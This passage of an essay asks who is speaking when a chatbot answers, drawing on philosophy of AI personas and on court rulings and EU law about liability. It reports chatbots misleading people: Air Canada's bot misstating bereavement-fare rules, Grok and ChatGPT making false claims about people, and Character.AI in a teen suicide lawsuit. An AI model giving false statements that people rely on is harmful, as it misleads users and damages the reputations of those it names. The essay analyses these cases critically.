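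Congdon raises a different objection to threads. Software could in principle alternate between two models token by token, and he expects the text would still make sense, though he has not tried it. He argues that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks there is no lasting interlocutor. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where the patient sees a new doctor each time. Even with full notes from the earlier appointments, the new doctor is a different person. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, an online essay, replies that the transcript is all a language model receives, so a fair comparison would give the second doctor the first one's brain and entire history. That reply works when the same model continues the conversation, but it doesn't cover a switch to another model.

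Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, propose that the character a user talks to arises between the user and one or more models, rather than inside the network. Each side predicts what the other will do, much as two players sustain their roles in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Keeling and Street count the character as real because crediting it with beliefs predicts the conversation better than any description of the hardware could. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*, fails that test because the castaway's own mind explains the whole conversation. They claim only that their view is plausible, and it depends on a disputed theory that being usefully predictable in this way is enough for having a mind.

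*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a simulator, made up of the model, the sampling and the interface, that plays characters but has no beliefs or goals of its own. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well, because it never had an object in mind.

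In this example, if the software draws sixteen replies to the final question and returns the highest-scoring one, the selector determines which object the chatbot appears to have had in mind all along.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before fine-tuning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this character. They distinguish it from the whole system a company deploys, and are unsure how much of the system's behaviour it explains.

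None of these accounts has an obvious place for a selector or a filter. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* comes closest, with a thought experiment about sampling. A person writes down five things to do, with a probability for each, and does whichever one a random device picks. If the device picks a walk over a pizza, the person who takes the walk is still the person who wrote the list. That seems right for a random device, but a reward model consistently scores some kinds of answer higher than others. If somebody else picked the walk from the list every day for a year, we would learn more about that person's preferences than about the writer's.

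A stock refusal is even harder to attribute, because the network didn't write it, although users see it under the same name as every other answer. It is the speaker's own statement only if the speaker is the whole scaffolded system. *The Artificial Self* includes that among six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI, which Loi lists as weights, instance, collective, lineage, character and scaffolded system. But the scaffolded system has little unity as a speaker, because one part deletes what another part wrote and the whole changes whenever an engineer adjusts a threshold. Asking the chatbot won't settle who is speaking, since *The Artificial Self* also reports that telling an AI which boundary to adopt can shift its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

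Perhaps nobody is speaking when a language model answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) raises a difficulty for anyone who denies that the words are the model's own. Many of the more striking phrases in the paper's conversations could not be found online at the time, so "it is not clear whose words they are".

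For practical purposes, a company makes a statement when it shows text to people who will rely on it, whichever component produced the text and even if no mind composed it. A departures board has no intentions, but the railway that puts it up is telling passengers when the train leaves. The explanation of Grok's behaviour in July 2025, for example, appeared on the same account as the bot's own posts, and only the wording ("we observed undesired responses") suggests that the company was speaking.

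### What courts have decided

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this practical view in the best-known ruling, the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

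Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He awarded CA$650.88 in damages, which came to CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

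Rivers did not have to find out which component had failed. Air Canada told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, and it may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. A scripted reply, an outdated document or an answer made up by a model would presumably have led to the same result. Under the ruling, evidence about the software could still matter, because the legal test was whether the airline had taken reasonable care. A company that had tested and filtered its chatbot's answers about fares could at least have argued that it had taken such care. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it failed to produce.

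Since January 2026, a California statute has barred one version of the airline's argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and argue that others were at fault, so a model's supplier and an app's developer could each use swap tests as evidence against the other.

In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received tax money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own because it had appeared on the company's account. In May of that year, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would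 not have taken the text as fact, given the warnings that ChatGPT displayed. The text around an answer can therefore affect whether the law treats the answer as a factual claim.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not as far as they concerned ideas the characters expressed. This approach lets a claimant challenge how the company built the software without settling who was speaking.

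The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' replies. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the judge declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model would be speech.

Google was also a defendant, although Character Technologies ran the app. The judge allowed the claim that Google was a "component part manufacturer". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Goldman, lists the supporting allegations, including that Google had first built the underlying model and had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A model's supplier may therefore be held responsible for a product whose prompts and filters another company controls, at least if the supplier helped to put the product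 together. The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled, so they were never tested at trial.

Stan also reports that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. This American law protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. To rely on it, a chatbot company has to argue that someone else provided the answer, which is difficult when the company's own software generated, selected and displayed that answer.

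Whether a chatbot is a product remains in dispute. OpenAI faces three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argues ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one. If courts accept that, people who blame a missing filter would need other grounds, such as negligence.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers in EU law

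The EU's AI Act draws almost the same line between model and scaffold as engineers do. Its recitals explain that a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. Suppose three companies stand behind a chatbot on an airline's website:

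| Company | What it does | Role under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Trains a model and sells access to it | Provider of the model |
| Software firm | Adds a prompt, selector and filter, and sells the result as its own chatbot | Provider of the system |
| Airline | Puts the chatbot on its website | Deployer |

One company can have more than one role. A laboratory with its own chat app is the provider of both the model and the system, and an airline that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name can also become a provider. A laboratory that supplies its model to a software firm has to give the firm documentation about the model's capabilities and limits. The firm has to design its system so that people know they are dealing with an AI.

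A business can become the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act by writing a new prompt. If it instructs a general chatbot to screen job applicants, for example, it changes the system's intended purpose to one that the Act classes as high-risk. The duties of high-risk providers do not apply yet.

Training can also change a company's role, but the threshold is high. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning on answers chosen by best-of-n selection would normally use far less. A software firm could therefore train its own selector's preferences into a model without becoming the model's provider by this measure.

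The Act sets duties that authorities enforce, but it does not determine who compensates an injured user. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly settles this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the product's maker and, if a component was defective, the component's maker. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property, but not purely financial losses such as an overpriced ticket.

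Courts applying the directive may have to decide whether a defect lay in the model or in what another company built around it. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. For a chatbot, the evidence would include the system prompt, the version of the model, the rejected candidates and the filter's decisions. A company can produce these only if its software stored them.
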